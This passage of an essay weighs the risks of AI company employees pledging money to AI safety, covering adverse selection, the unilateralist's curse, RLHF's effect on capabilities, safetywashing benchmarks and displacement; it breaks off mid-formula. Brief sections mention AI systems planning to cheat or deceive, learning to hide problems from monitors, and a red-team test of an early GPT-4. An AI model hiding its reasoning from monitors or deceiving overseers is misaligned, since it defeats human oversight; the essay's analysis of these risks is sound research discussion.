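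The scorers also had trouble deciding what counted as keeping a vague promise. Two of them separately judged each company on every question, and they agreed about three-quarters of the time before discussing the rest. For the broadest promises, they gave credit for any constructive step, even if the company was also doing something that worked against the promise. Meta got credit for protecting children because it worked with two child-protection organizations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. By the same standard, Owen would count as keeping the AI safety pledge.

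### The case that pledges attract good donors

These examples all concern organizations, which had more to gain from signing than an individual would. A chemical company could hope for some protection from lawsuits and regulators, and an investment firm for new clients. An employee who gives away $50,000 gets little more than admiration at work. So the people who sign are likely to be more worried about AI and more generous than their colleagues. They may also know more about AI than most donors, which should help them recognize research that would mainly speed up capabilities, unless they are drawn to research that resembles their own.

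The original proposal was partly modeled on Giving What We Can, whose pledge asks people to give at least 10% of their income. Alana HF, a staff member there, argued in a personal capacity on the Effective Altruism Forum that the pledge is much more likely to raise people's giving than to lower it, because the average person gives 2–3%. For someone who earns $300,000, going from 2.5% to 10% means giving another $22,500 a year. She also argued that very few people outside the effective altruism movement have heard of the pledge, so a member who talks about it may reach people who would never otherwise hear of it.

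A critic in the same discussion pointed out that some people who pledge are only advertising donations they had already planned to make. Alana HF agreed, but thought their example could still help make generous giving normal. She was explaining why she believed in the pledge, and didn't offer data on who signs it or how much they would have given without it.

A voluntary program may affect people who never join it. After Responsible Care began, the chemical industry cut its emissions faster, but the extra improvement came from firms that weren't members. King and Lenox suggested that the program might have turned public attention toward those firms. Employees who don't sign an AI safety pledge might feel similar pressure to start giving.

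If a pledge spreads from friend to friend, though, the effect of the new money depends on what the new signers learn about where to give. A new member of Giving What We Can at least has to look for charities that seem effective, while a vague AI safety pledge specifies only a percentage and the label "AI safety". Someone who signs because Ruth did may ask her for advice and end up giving nearly as well as she does, but someone who follows Owen will probably hear about his friends' research group.

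## Which projects get the money

If established funders have already turned down the research group run by Owen's friends, the group has good reason to look for new donors. Someone who has just signed a pledge and hears about the group at work probably won't know about the rejections. Weak projects can get funded this way even if every donor is honest and careful.

### Why the best-looking project disappoints

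A donor who compares several projects and funds the one with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated. Every estimate contains some error, and the top project probably ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the donor overestimated it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) named this problem and illustrates it with three options that are all worth exactly zero. Each estimate is right on average, with a standard deviation of 1, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so a donor who picks that option should expect it to fall short by 0.85. The shortfall is smaller when the options' true values are further apart.

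A donor can correct an estimate by combining it with what they already believed about projects of that kind. Suppose the true values of safety projects follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and that each funder's estimate adds a random error that also has a variance of 1. (This makes half of all projects harmful, which is more pessimistic than most safety donors would accept, but it keeps the arithmetic simple.) Because errors vary as much as true values do, half of any high estimate is error on average, so a project that a donor rates at +2 has an expected value of 1. Choosing by estimates still beats choosing at random, which would give an average value of 0. On average, the highest-rated of ten projects would have an estimated value of about 2.2 and a true value of about 1.1.

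If *n* funders have made independent estimates, the expected value is

(sum of the estimates) ÷ (*n* + 1).

If one donor rates a project at +2 and two other funders each rate it at −1, its expected value is (2 − 1 − 1) ÷ 4 = 0. The sum is divided by 4 because the donor's starting belief counts as a fourth estimate, of zero.

A new donor rarely sees other funders' estimates, but even knowing that they rejected a project is informative. If the donor with the +2 estimate learns only that one other funder put the value below zero, the expected value drops from 1 to about 0.44. With two such funders, it drops to about 0.10, so a project that looked excellent is barely worth funding.

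*Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking* (Linch, 2023) describes applications that Linch assessed for the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk and other long-term dangers. One application was full of buzzwords and came with endorsements from people in the field, but the fund's assessors couldn't tell how the work differed from capabilities research. Another applicant had produced no results from an earlier grant and hadn't explained why. Other donors later funded many of the projects on Linch's list. Some said they had backed a project because they were confident the fund would and they could pay faster, but the fund had already rejected several of those projects.

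Funders often keep their reasons for rejecting a project private, because they have promised confidentiality or don't want to put off future applicants. Linch also changed details to protect people's identities, so outsiders can't check whether the rejections were right. At least one worry was wrong. Linch had doubts about an applicant's record, but another funder funded the applicant without looking into it, and none of the problems Linch feared occurred. A donor who treated every rejection as decisive would also miss projects that nobody else had looked at, or that others had declined for reasons the donor doesn't share.

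Stein-Perlman (2026), in *Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker*, advises new grantmakers to check with others who might know more, because a donor's money makes a difference mainly when nobody else wanted to fund the project. But checking takes time. In a comment on Linch's post, someone from Manifund, an online platform for charitable grants, said it had consulted other funders on only about 2 of its first 20 grants, mostly because it didn't want to bother them.

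### One willing donor is enough

In 1859 a landowner, Thomas Austin, released a dozen or two rabbits in Australia, expecting them to do little harm. Many other people could have done the same and hadn't. The rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) uses the story to illustrate what happens when any member of a group can act without the others' consent. Even if everyone wants what is best, the person who acts will tend to be the one who most overestimates the benefits.

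A research project may need only one funder. If each funder has a probability *p* of wrongly judging a harmful project to be good, the chance that at least one of *N* funders will pay for it is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If errors are the same size as before, a funder has a 16% chance of giving a positive estimate to a project whose true value is −1. The table shows what happens if each funder backs every project it gives a positive estimate.

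| Funders deciding separately | Chance that someone funds a project worth +1 | Chance that someone funds a project worth −1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% |
| 2 | 97% | 29% |
| 4 | 99.9% | 50% |
| 10 | almost 100% | 82% |

The second funder is a real help to the good project. After that, extra funders mostly help the bad one.

Funders can correct for this without talking to each other if they know roughly how many of them there are. Bostrom and colleagues calculated that each funder should require an estimate of at least 0.54 if there are two funders, and at least 1 if there are four. If four funders all follow that rule, the chance that someone pays for the project worth −1 falls from 50% to 9%, while the good project still has a 94% chance of being funded. Signers of a vague pledge would struggle to apply the rule because they can't know how many other people have considered the same project.

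How far the model applies is disputable. A project that can't start without a dozen backers is much less exposed to one donor's mistake. According to *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, Bostrom and his co-authors concede that history doesn't clearly support their advice to defer to the group.

Caution can also reduce the good a donor does, because some projects may be worth far more than the rest. One commenter on Linch's post imagined 100 projects, of which one does 1,000 units of good, four do 100 units of harm each and the others do nothing. Funding all of them produces a net gain of 600 units, while a cautious donor might miss the one that matters. But if two projects do 1,000 units of good each and three do 1,000 units of harm each, funding everything produces a net loss of 1,000. The commenter thought the best projects do much more good than the worst do harm. Stein-Perlman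 agrees that most of a grantmaker's value comes from finding outstanding projects, but makes an exception for grants that could do serious harm beyond wasting the money. That exception covers research that might speed up AI.

### Sharing the gains but not the harms

Some charity reformers want to pay for good works after the results are known. *Impact Markets*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains how this would work. The founders of a charitable project sell shares in it to investors who hope to make a profit. If the project succeeds, foundations or other altruistic buyers pay for its impact, and the investors get back more than they put in.

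*Impact markets may incentivize predictably net-negative projects* (2022) points out that investors in this arrangement have no financial reason to prefer a project that has no effect to a disastrous one, because shares in either are worth nothing. A commenter gave the example of a project with an even chance of saving one life or killing two people, which on average means a net loss of half a life. If a foundation would pay $100,000 if the project saved someone, an investor should be willing to pay up to $50,000 for the shares, even knowing that the project is expected to do more harm than good.

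Commenters suggested making founders put down a deposit that they would lose if the project did harm, or buy insurance against it. Others doubted that such rules would last, because a rival market could attract investors by dropping them. A team building an impact market replied that buyers should pay only for projects that had looked good and safe before they began. The team also argued that prize contests already reward success in the same way, and that investors with local knowledge could find good projects that a few busy foundations would miss. The post had already given two reasons to doubt that buyers would pay only for projects that had looked safe beforehand. A gamble that paid off looks safer in hindsight than it was, and some buyers will pay for whatever results they like.

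Employees who sign a vague pledge have similarly lopsided incentives, even though they aren't hoping to sell shares. A donor may win colleagues' admiration for supporting a project before it became famous, but doesn't have to pay for the harm if a grant speeds up capabilities.

### How well experts judge safety research

These problems would matter less if donors could judge projects accurately. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, measured how much researchers agree about which safety proposals are good. Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience scored 135 proposals written by an AI model. Four of them scored each proposal alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

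Before the discussions, two researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% after the discussions, counting only judgments in which the researcher felt strongly confident. For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs in which a confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart on a five-point scale. They estimated that other researchers would match those choices 77% of the time. The best AI model they tested, Claude Fable 5, matched them 60% of the time. Because the 77% applies to the clearest cases, a donor choosing between two plausible proposals can expect experts to disagree more often.

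In the worked example with errors of variance 1, two funders comparing a random pair of projects would prefer the same one two-thirds of the time. The researchers agreed that often only when they were confident and had talked to a colleague, so real estimates may contain much more error than the example assumes.

Professional grantmakers may do better than this. The proposals all came from the same AI system, which had already filtered out its weaker ideas, so they may have been more alike than the projects pitched to a donor. In the first round, the researchers had about six minutes per proposal. A commenter on *TASTE* objected that this was too little time to form a considered opinion. A grantmaker can spend weeks on a decision and ask people who have worked with the applicant. But experts who agree could all be wrong, and nobody carried out the proposed research to test their judgments.

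Baig and colleagues also looked at why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal, which a second reading would fix. The most common cause, at 23%, was different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work or how future AI systems would behave. These expectations are the "models" in the original objection to the pledge, and specialists can differ on them even after reading the same proposal carefully.

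### When the donors work for AI companies

When many people give, their random errors partly cancel out, but donors who share an employer may err in the same direction. A user of the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that donors inside the industry would be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them", according to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* (2026). The article suggests that groups whose work makes Anthropic look responsible, including those that run safety tests or design practical rules for AI companies, could receive a great deal of money. According to the article, little of the money is expected to reach PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI.

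Nobody has to intend this. An employee who thought Anthropic was making the world much more dangerous would probably have left, so the people who remain to donate are likely to favor work compatible with the company's plans. The danger is greatest for groups that are supposed to check on the company. Anthropic's safety policy calls for outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company. Transformer reports that Holden Karnofsky, who led the latest revision of that policy, has acknowledged that Anthropic's employees could become a major source of donations for the nonprofits best placed to do the reviewing.

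An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum predicted that within five years, money from Anthropic shares would make up more than 40% of the funding for AI safety nonprofits, and that groups that had called for binding limits on AI companies would grow more slowly than the rest. The essay also listed results that would prove it wrong, such as the field getting more than half its money from outside the industry. It had no figures for how much of the funding came from each source at the time. Pollard (2026) reports in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* that many employees can't sell or give away most of their stock until the spring of 2027, so the test of these predictions has barely begun.

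Some recipients restrict which donations they accept to protect their independence. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems and assesses the risks they pose, was once open to donations from individual employees of AI companies. *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes* mentioned limits such as excluding senior decision-makers and keeping these gifts below half of METR's funding. By March 2026, METR was telling Transformer that it took no money from AI companies, their executives or anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was usually stricter in practice. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out gifts from any employee of a frontier AI company, including gifts that an employee directs someone else to make. METR is still not completely independent of these companies, since it uses large amounts of free access to their models.

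Other groups are less strict. Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, accepts money from AI companies. In March 2026 Transformer found no published policies at the Center for AI Safety, FAR AI or the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on donations from employees of leading AI companies.

Under METR's rule, the employees most likely to sign the pledge can't donate to METR, even if they consider it the best safety group. If the groups that care most about independence refuse employees' donations, that money will go disproportionately to groups that care less about independence, whatever the donors prefer.

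### Diverse staff, expert advisers and new funders

Employees of an AI company would not all fund the same things. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports tension at the company between groups that include effective altruists and people hoping to profit from its stock market listing. Some employees may support the company's critics, and others may give to global health or not give at all. The essay on the Effective Altruism Forum accepted much of this, but argued that shared employers, friends and advisers would lead employees to agree enough to affect which groups grow.

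The little evidence available is inconclusive. Transformer counted $401,250 in donations from Anthropic employees to four politicians' campaigns. At least two of the politicians support AI safety regulation. The donations might suggest that employees will pay for limits on their own industry, or only that they agree with their employer, which had given $20 million to a group backing those two.

Employees can get help choosing projects. Longview Philanthropy and Coefficient Giving advise large donors on AI safety, and their staff are more likely than a busy engineer to know which projects other funders have rejected. Transformer quotes the philosopher Leif Wenar, who would welcome AI employees spending money to improve their own industry because they know it better than anyone. That knowledge may be less useful for deciding whether their employer needs tougher criticism.

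New donors could also correct an existing bias. Coefficient Giving supplies a large share of the charitable money for AI safety, and has publicly asked other funders to "correct our blind spots and make new bets". Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists a grant of $22.7 million from Coefficient Giving in October 2026 alone. A group that Coefficient Giving has misjudged may have few other sources of money, and an employee with $50,000 to give could keep a small one running. Transformer, whose own main funder is Coefficient Giving, notes that employees can correct the bias only if they don't leave their decisions to Coefficient Giving.

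The figures for the unilateralist's curse compare employees who judge projects for themselves with employees who all follow one adviser. If four employees judge independently, a project worth +1 will almost certainly find a backer, and a project worth −1 has a 50% chance of finding one. If all four follow one adviser, those chances fall to 84% and 16%, and none of them will fund a good project that the adviser has misjudged. Employees who decide independently can fund good projects that the main funders have overlooked, but they will also fund more bad ones unless they set a higher bar.

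## How safety funding can speed up AI or change how hard it is to align

A safety grant can do harm even when the research succeeds, because companies may use the results to build more capable systems sooner. Other projects make future systems easier or harder to control.

A grant can therefore change how soon dangerous AI systems arrive, how easy they are to align, and what people know, including how accurately companies, governments and voters judge the danger.

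Suppose dangerous systems are 60 months away, and researchers need another 66 months to learn how to align them. They will finish six months too late. The table shows how some invented grants might change that.

| What the grant pays for | Dangerous systems arrive in | Alignment research takes | Researchers finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| No grant | 60 months | 66 months | 6 months late |
| A training method that makes AI more obedient, if investors hardly react | 58 months | 61 months | 3 months late |
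| The same method, if investors rush in | 54 months | 61 months | 7 months late |
| A faster design whose reasoning nobody can read | 59 months | 72 months | 13 months late |
| A test that exposes a hidden flaw | 60 months | 66 months | 6 months late |

The training method saves researchers five months whether or not investors rush in, but it does more harm than good if it also makes dangerous systems arrive six months sooner. The test doesn't directly change how long the research takes or when dangerous systems arrive. But it might lead a government to delay the most dangerous systems, or lead investors to believe that AI is more powerful than they had thought.

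Subtracting months like this may understate the harm from speed. Researchers can use AI systems to study safety, and *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that if progress goes twice as fast, they have only half as long to use each generation of systems for that work. But spreading the same progress over more months also adds risk. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a risk that builds up every month a system is in use, because each month brings new chances for people to misuse it or for it to act against its developers' intentions.

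### From robot backflips to chatbots

The best-known example of safety research that sped up AI is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program tries different actions and receives a numerical reward, and training makes the rewarded actions more likely. This works well for a game that has a score, but it is much harder to write a formula for checking whether a robot has scrambled an egg properly.

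Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, replaced the formula with people's judgments. A person watched two clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or a video game and picked the better one. A second program, the reward model, learned to predict these choices. If it gives the clips total scores of *r*₁ and *r*₂, the predicted chance that a person will prefer the first clip is

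*e*^*r*₁ ÷ (*e*^*r*₁ + *e*^*r*₂).

A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about an hour of human feedback. A reward model scored the robot's behavior, and the scores were used to predict which of two attempts a person would choose. Equal scores give each attempt a 50% chance, and a lead of one point gives the higher-scoring attempt about 73%. Training adjusts the reward model until its predictions fit what people chose, while the robot practices whatever earns a high predicted score.

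The researchers worked at DeepMind and at OpenAI, then a nonprofit started with donors' money. They had a safety motive. People worried that AI systems would pursue objectives that didn't match human values, and a way to communicate real goals to a machine would be a step toward solving that problem.

OpenAI later applied the method to GPT-3, a language model trained to predict the next word of internet text. GPT-3 had absorbed a great deal of information but was bad at following instructions. When asked in French for a story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced a list of other story ideas. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues describe the work in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers and rank the model's own attempts. They trained GPT-3 on the written answers, built a reward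 model from the rankings, and then used reinforcement learning to raise the score the reward model predicted. Given the same prompt, the resulting model, InstructGPT, began telling the story.

The contractors preferred answers from a version of InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion, they preferred InstructGPT's answers 85% of the time. InstructGPT also made up information about half as often as GPT-3 on tasks where the answer should have come only from the text supplied.

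Customers pay for useful answers, and the small model was better than the large one at doing what they asked. It didn't necessarily know as much, and RLHF at first lowered the models' scores on several standard tests. The RLHF training for the largest model took less than 2% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, and Ouyang and colleagues concluded that, for their customers' tasks, spending more on aligning existing models was a better investment than training larger ones. An early reaction, *InstructGPT, and the arrival of RLHF*, recommended the work even to people who cared only about capabilities.

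*Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023), a report for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, describes how this kind of success can speed up AI. A more useful system brings in more revenue, which the developer can spend on training the next one. It can also attract competitors, and it may help engineers with their own AI research. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, Google's parent company reportedly declared a "code red" and put much more effort into AI products.

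### How much time RLHF cost

Two months after ChatGPT's release, Christiano (2023) defended his work on RLHF in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research*. Before 2017, he wrote, many researchers considered it impractical to train AI with expensive human judgments, so they had little interest in the deeper problems with this approach, such as that people may approve of an answer that only looks good. A working version let researchers study such failures instead of guessing about them. Several more ambitious proposals depend on the same techniques, including one in which AI systems debate each other in front of a human judge.

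He accepted that RLHF had made AI more useful but thought it had little effect on speed, because other methods worked nearly as well and companies would have developed RLHF eventually. His "wild" guess was that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI a few days closer. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days.

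A critic replied that ChatGPT alone had advanced capabilities as much as an extra $10 billion of investment would have, and that most of its success was due to RLHF. Christiano thought people were impressed mainly because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT for conversation and made it much easier to use than earlier models, and because few of them had noticed how good language models had become. Others in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* compared two earlier OpenAI models, one trained with RLHF and the other on written examples and highly rated answers. Christiano called the difference modest. The critic argued that companies couldn't build a good product without RLHF, citing Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which was behaving erratically and apparently hadn't had the same training. None of these comparisons isolates the effect of RLHF, because OpenAI may have changed other things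 between models.

The disagreement narrowed when the two compared definitions. The critic counted $200 billion to $500 billion of total AI investment, so the extra $10 billion was an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano found that plausible. He estimated that without ChatGPT's release, powerful AI would have arrived one to four weeks later. The critic still expected more harm than Christiano did, partly because the new money would go more directly into building general-purpose AI than most investment did.

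These are informal guesses, and the estimate of one to four weeks is for the whole product rather than RLHF. They are still useful for judging the size of the problem. If RLHF brought dangerous systems two weeks closer, it was worth doing as long as it brought solutions to alignment more than two weeks closer, but nobody has measured whether it did.

Another commenter objected that if companies would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work did little good as well as little harm. Christiano replied that doing something sooner matters, and that people need to estimate both the harm and the benefit. A donor should at least make the same assumption for both estimates about what would have happened without the grant. If a company would have developed a method a year later without it, the donor should count a year of safety benefits and the harm from a year of faster AI progress.

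Researchers with a company's resources developed RLHF, so it is weak evidence of how often charitable grants speed up AI. But the early stages of an influential method can be cheap. The 2017 experiments with human feedback each took between 30 minutes and five hours of contractors' time, and companies later paid for the far more expensive work of turning the method into products. A grant to a university group could start a similar process.

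### Safety tests that measure capabilities

Donors may not avoid this problem by paying only for work that improves a safety score. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) found in *Safetywashing* that many of the scores then in use rose with general ability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting ordinary improvements in AI as progress on safety, intentionally or not.

They took the results of 26 chat models on 12 standard tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. Models that did well on one test tended to do well on the others, so a single weighted combination of the scores accounted for about 71% of the variation. They used this combination as each model's capabilities score. Then they ranked the models by capabilities score and by each safety test, and calculated how closely the two rankings matched. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, and −100% means one is the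 reverse of the other. The table gives some of the correlations, with every safety test scored so that higher is safer.

| Safety test | Intended subject | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Supervising AI on long texts | 89% |
| ETHICS | Moral knowledge | 82% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers people prefer | 79% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally | 33% |
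| BBQ (ambiguous questions) | Avoiding stereotypes | −37% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Behaving ethically in text games | −50% |
| Sycophancy | Not just agreeing with the user | −67% |

For comparison, the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance exams, have a correlation of about 82%, so TruthfulQA was about as closely correlated with general ability as these two sections are with each other. More capable models scored worse on sycophancy, so waiting for better models would not have fixed it.

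A high correlation shows that more capable models get higher safety scores, but it doesn't prove that a grant to improve a safety score will speed up AI. A researcher might find a way to make models more truthful without making them better at anything else. A project can also have no connection with capabilities because it is useless. Ren and colleagues similarly warned that a low correlation doesn't make a test a good one. Their results also come from models that are now several generations old.

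Newer studies suggest that the problem remains, but that safety tests don't divide neatly into real and fake ones. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 tests and found that safety tests meant to measure the same thing often ranked the models quite differently. One common score from BBQ, a test of social bias, agreed more closely with reasoning tests than with other bias tests. Developers often report that score as their only measure of bias when they release a model.

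For AI agents, which carry out tasks as well as answer questions, the scoring rule can determine whether a test seems to measure capabilities. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) examined R-Judge, which asks a model whether records of an agent's actions show unsafe behavior. R-Judge's correlation with a general knowledge test was 76% under the official score, but only 16% when they counted how often a model recognized harmless records as harmless. Under the official score, a program that always answered "unsafe" would also have beaten five of the 21 models, even though all five could tell some safe records from unsafe ones.

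*A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race* (2026) proposes a fund that would pay only for projects whose measured correlation with capabilities was below a set limit. This would at least make applicants address whether their work advances capabilities. But Ren and colleagues measured this correlation for tests, across many finished models, and a donor has to choose projects before the research exists. Much safety work also doesn't aim to improve a test score. The fund would need some other way to reject projects that had no effect at all, since they would also fall below the limit.

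### Epoch AI and Mechanize

A group that doesn't develop AI can still contribute to capabilities through its data and staff. Epoch AI, for instance, mainly produces knowledge about AI. Its *Support us* page lists about $13 million from Coefficient Giving between June 2022 and April 2024.

In November 2024 Epoch introduced FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems that more than 60 mathematicians had helped to write. It was meant to show how good AI systems were becoming at advanced mathematics. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, the public did not learn that OpenAI had paid for the work until the company announced a record score. Epoch acknowledged that it should have been more open about this. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* explains that OpenAI had commissioned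 300 questions, owned them, and could see the problems and solutions for all but 50.

The FrontierMath benchmark gave the public a better idea of what AI could do. It also gave OpenAI a large set of difficult problems with answers, which would help its engineers see which changes to a model were working even if they never trained on the problems. Coefficient Giving later contributed $70,000 to improve the benchmark. A donor who cares about AI risk could reasonably fund that work to inform the public, while accepting that developers would benefit too.

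Three former Epoch staff then started a company to automate human labor. In *Announcing Mechanize Inc*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) said they planned to sell the data and tests that AI developers would need to automate work completely, and noted that workers worldwide earn around $60 trillion a year. According to The Decoder's *Mechanize is building digital offices to train AI agents*, the company builds simulated offices in which AI agents practice computer tasks, starting with software development. Fortune reported that the head of PauseAI's American branch called Besiroglu, who had co-founded Epoch, a traitor.

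Chris Leong, who writes on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that funders and employers should consider what people will do after they leave, because a job gives them skills, contacts and a reputation. Leong also thought the episode would make it harder for forecasting groups to hire people with varied opinions, and would make others less willing to share information freely with those groups.

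Barnett defended the company in the same discussion. He thought that faster AI would bring medical and economic benefits to people alive now, without predictable long-term harm large enough to outweigh them. He also doubted that automating software engineering would set off a runaway acceleration in AI. If he is right, Epoch's funders have nothing to regret. Another participant pointed out that a forecasting group that hires only people who expect dangerous AI soon will produce forecasts that reflect that view. Someone replied that some people expect slow progress and still don't want to speed it up, so a group can include a range of views on timing without hiring anyone who wants to accelerate AI.

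It is hard to say how much of Mechanize's work resulted from Epoch's grants. The founders might have started a similar company anyway, and Epoch's research may have done far more good than their departure did harm. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch another $26 million in 2026, so it evidently still values the group. A donor considering a grant in 2022 could have asked what Epoch's staff thought about speeding up AI, but a promise to fund "safety causes" would not have required the donor to ask.

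### Making AI easier or harder to align

Some of the most capable AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025) describe this as a valuable but fragile opportunity for safety. A person or another AI system that reads the reasoning may notice a plan to cheat or deceive. Developers could lose this way of catching such plans by switching to designs that reason in numbers instead of words, or by training systems in ways that make the written reasoning a poor guide to what the system is doing.

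Donations to AI safety could make AI easier or harder to align. Better methods for reading a system's reasoning would give developers a reason to keep that reasoning readable. A grant to make AI oversight cheaper might lead to less readable reasoning if the researchers found that their monitoring system ran faster when it didn't reason in words, and companies then copied the design for their products. Training a system to satisfy a monitor can also teach it to hide the problem the monitor is meant to catch.

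The choice of training data can also have unplanned effects. InstructGPT tended to give cautious, noncommittal answers even to simple questions. Ouyang and colleagues suspected this was partly because they had told their contractors to reward humility, and the reward model had learned to favor hedging. InstructGPT also sometimes accepted false premises. For example, it offered several theories when asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. This may have happened because few of the training examples contained false premises.

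People even disagree about whether RLHF made AI easier to align. One of Christiano's critics preferred models that only predict text, because their behavior should stay close to what people ordinarily write, whereas RLHF pushes a model away from that unpredictably. Others worried that RLHF would hide bad behavior without removing its cause. Christiano replied that developers would use cruder fixes without RLHF, and that it made it easier to create realistic failures for researchers to study. He thought a system trained with RLHF was probably no more dangerous than an equally useful one built another way, but he was uncertain and wanted experiments.

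A system that is easier to align is also easier for bad people to use. InstructGPT produced fewer toxic answers than GPT-3 when asked to be respectful, and much more toxic ones when asked to be toxic. Guest and colleagues cite a tester who used an early version of GPT-4 that RLHF had trained to be helpful but not yet harmless. The tester pretended to be an anti-AI radical and received suggestions for assassinating named leaders in the field. A second round of RLHF trained the public version to be more harmless, so the same technique produced two very different systems.

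The danger is greater if the developer or a government has bad intentions. *Position* (2026) warns that alignment researchers are unintentionally building tools for censorship, but it opposes stopping the research because badly aligned systems are dangerous too. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) recommends looking for methods that prevent an AI takeover without giving anyone detailed control over what a system does. It also suggests that technical papers on alignment briefly assess how people could misuse the results. A donor worried mainly about dictators might therefore see harm in a project that a donor worried about rogue AI would gladly fund.

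Progress on alignment can also lead people to underestimate how much work remains. Guest and colleagues warn that visible improvements could create a false sense of security, persuading people that a system is safe while its most serious flaws remain, and that companies could release systems they would otherwise have held back. In that case, the grant would have made the systems somewhat easier to align but left people less able to judge the remaining danger.

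Donors could also pay for AI agents that do some of the alignment research, which might produce much more of it per dollar. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests that automation could speed up both safety and capabilities research, but that safety may benefit less because it is harder to measure. An agent that runs experiments on sycophancy can probably run them on coding ability too. Grants for better research agents could therefore reduce the months in both columns of the table of invented grants, and a donor would need some reason to expect a larger reduction in the alignment column.

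### Whether safety research can avoid speeding up AI

Commenters on Gao's post disagreed about whether researchers should try to avoid contributing to capabilities. One argued that alignment depends on the details of real systems, so researchers had to see what advanced AI looked like and how companies trained it before they could make much progress. This person thought RLHF was both a safety method and a capabilities method, and that future alignment methods would be too, so "trying to avoid capability contributions also means avoiding alignment contributions."

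The other commenter agreed with that sentence but drew the opposite conclusion. They argued that if the two can't be separated, it would be better to slow both and use the time to prepare, for example by making companies legally responsible for what their algorithms do. The first commenter thought such a slowdown nearly impossible, and argued that if only the people worried about AI risk stopped working on AI, progress would slow by perhaps 1% and the companies would be left with less cautious staff. The commenters disagree mostly about whether AI can be slowed, which studying RLHF can't settle.

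Gao took a position between these two. He thought some safety work was good for the world, but "average lab safety work is probably bad". He didn't present evidence for this in the discussion, but he has worked at OpenAI for five years and has seen more of this work than most donors will. His view concerns research inside companies. Outside groups have less access to the companies' most advanced systems and less pressure to improve the companies' products, so their average project could be better or just less relevant.

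Companies spend so much on capabilities that there is less reason to worry about safety funding speeding up AI. The person who proposed the donation pledge guessed that companies spend a thousand times as much on capabilities as the world spends on safety. If that is right, and a quarter of all safety money ended up advancing capabilities, it would add only 0.025% to what companies already spend. Christiano made a similar argument about people, since safety researchers are a small part of the field and aren't trying to speed it up. Guest and colleagues also doubted that accidental discoveries by safety researchers would add much when so many others are trying to make the same discoveries.

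But spending is a poor measure of an idea's value. By the contractors' ratings, RLHF improved GPT-3 more than a hundredfold increase in size would have, using less than 2% of the computing power it took to train GPT-3 originally. A donor can reasonably expect most safety grants to have almost no effect on the speed of AI. The average effect might still depend heavily on a few methods that companies adopt everywhere, and those methods could also do the most for safety.

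People who know the field well often disagree about whether a safety project will help or do harm. In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, a founder complains of hearing opposite verdicts on the same idea from different people, and sometimes from the same person a month later. One reply claimed that every company started by safety-conscious people had done more harm than good, but its writer later narrowed the claim to companies building the most advanced general-purpose AI. Another reply called interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI systems, a "no brainer" as long as it really worked. Yet Guest and colleagues cite a team that credited interpretability research with inspiring an advance in capabilities, a new design for handling longer texts.

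Gao has tried to distinguish his own research on RLHF from work that makes RLHF work better, which he said his pledge would have ruled out. He said his research studied how a system can earn a high predicted score without doing what people want. That kind of research mainly changes what people know, but it could still speed up AI, because a company that understands why RLHF fails is better able to improve it.

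## How companies and other funders respond to a donation

A company that wants to fix a fault in its AI system may pay for the research with its own money. If a donor pays first, the company can spend that money on something else. The grant then adds less research than it paid for, because some of that research would have happened anyway.

Displacement is the share of a donation that other funders cancel by spending less on the same thing. Suppose donors give $1 million for tests that catch AI systems leaking customers' private data, and companies respond by cutting their own spending on such tests by $800,000. Displacement is then 80%. Total spending on the tests rises by $200,000, and the companies have $800,000 for other uses.

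Let *v* be the good that a dollar of safety work does, *h* the harm that a dollar freed for the companies does, and *x* the displacement. The effect of donating *D* dollars is

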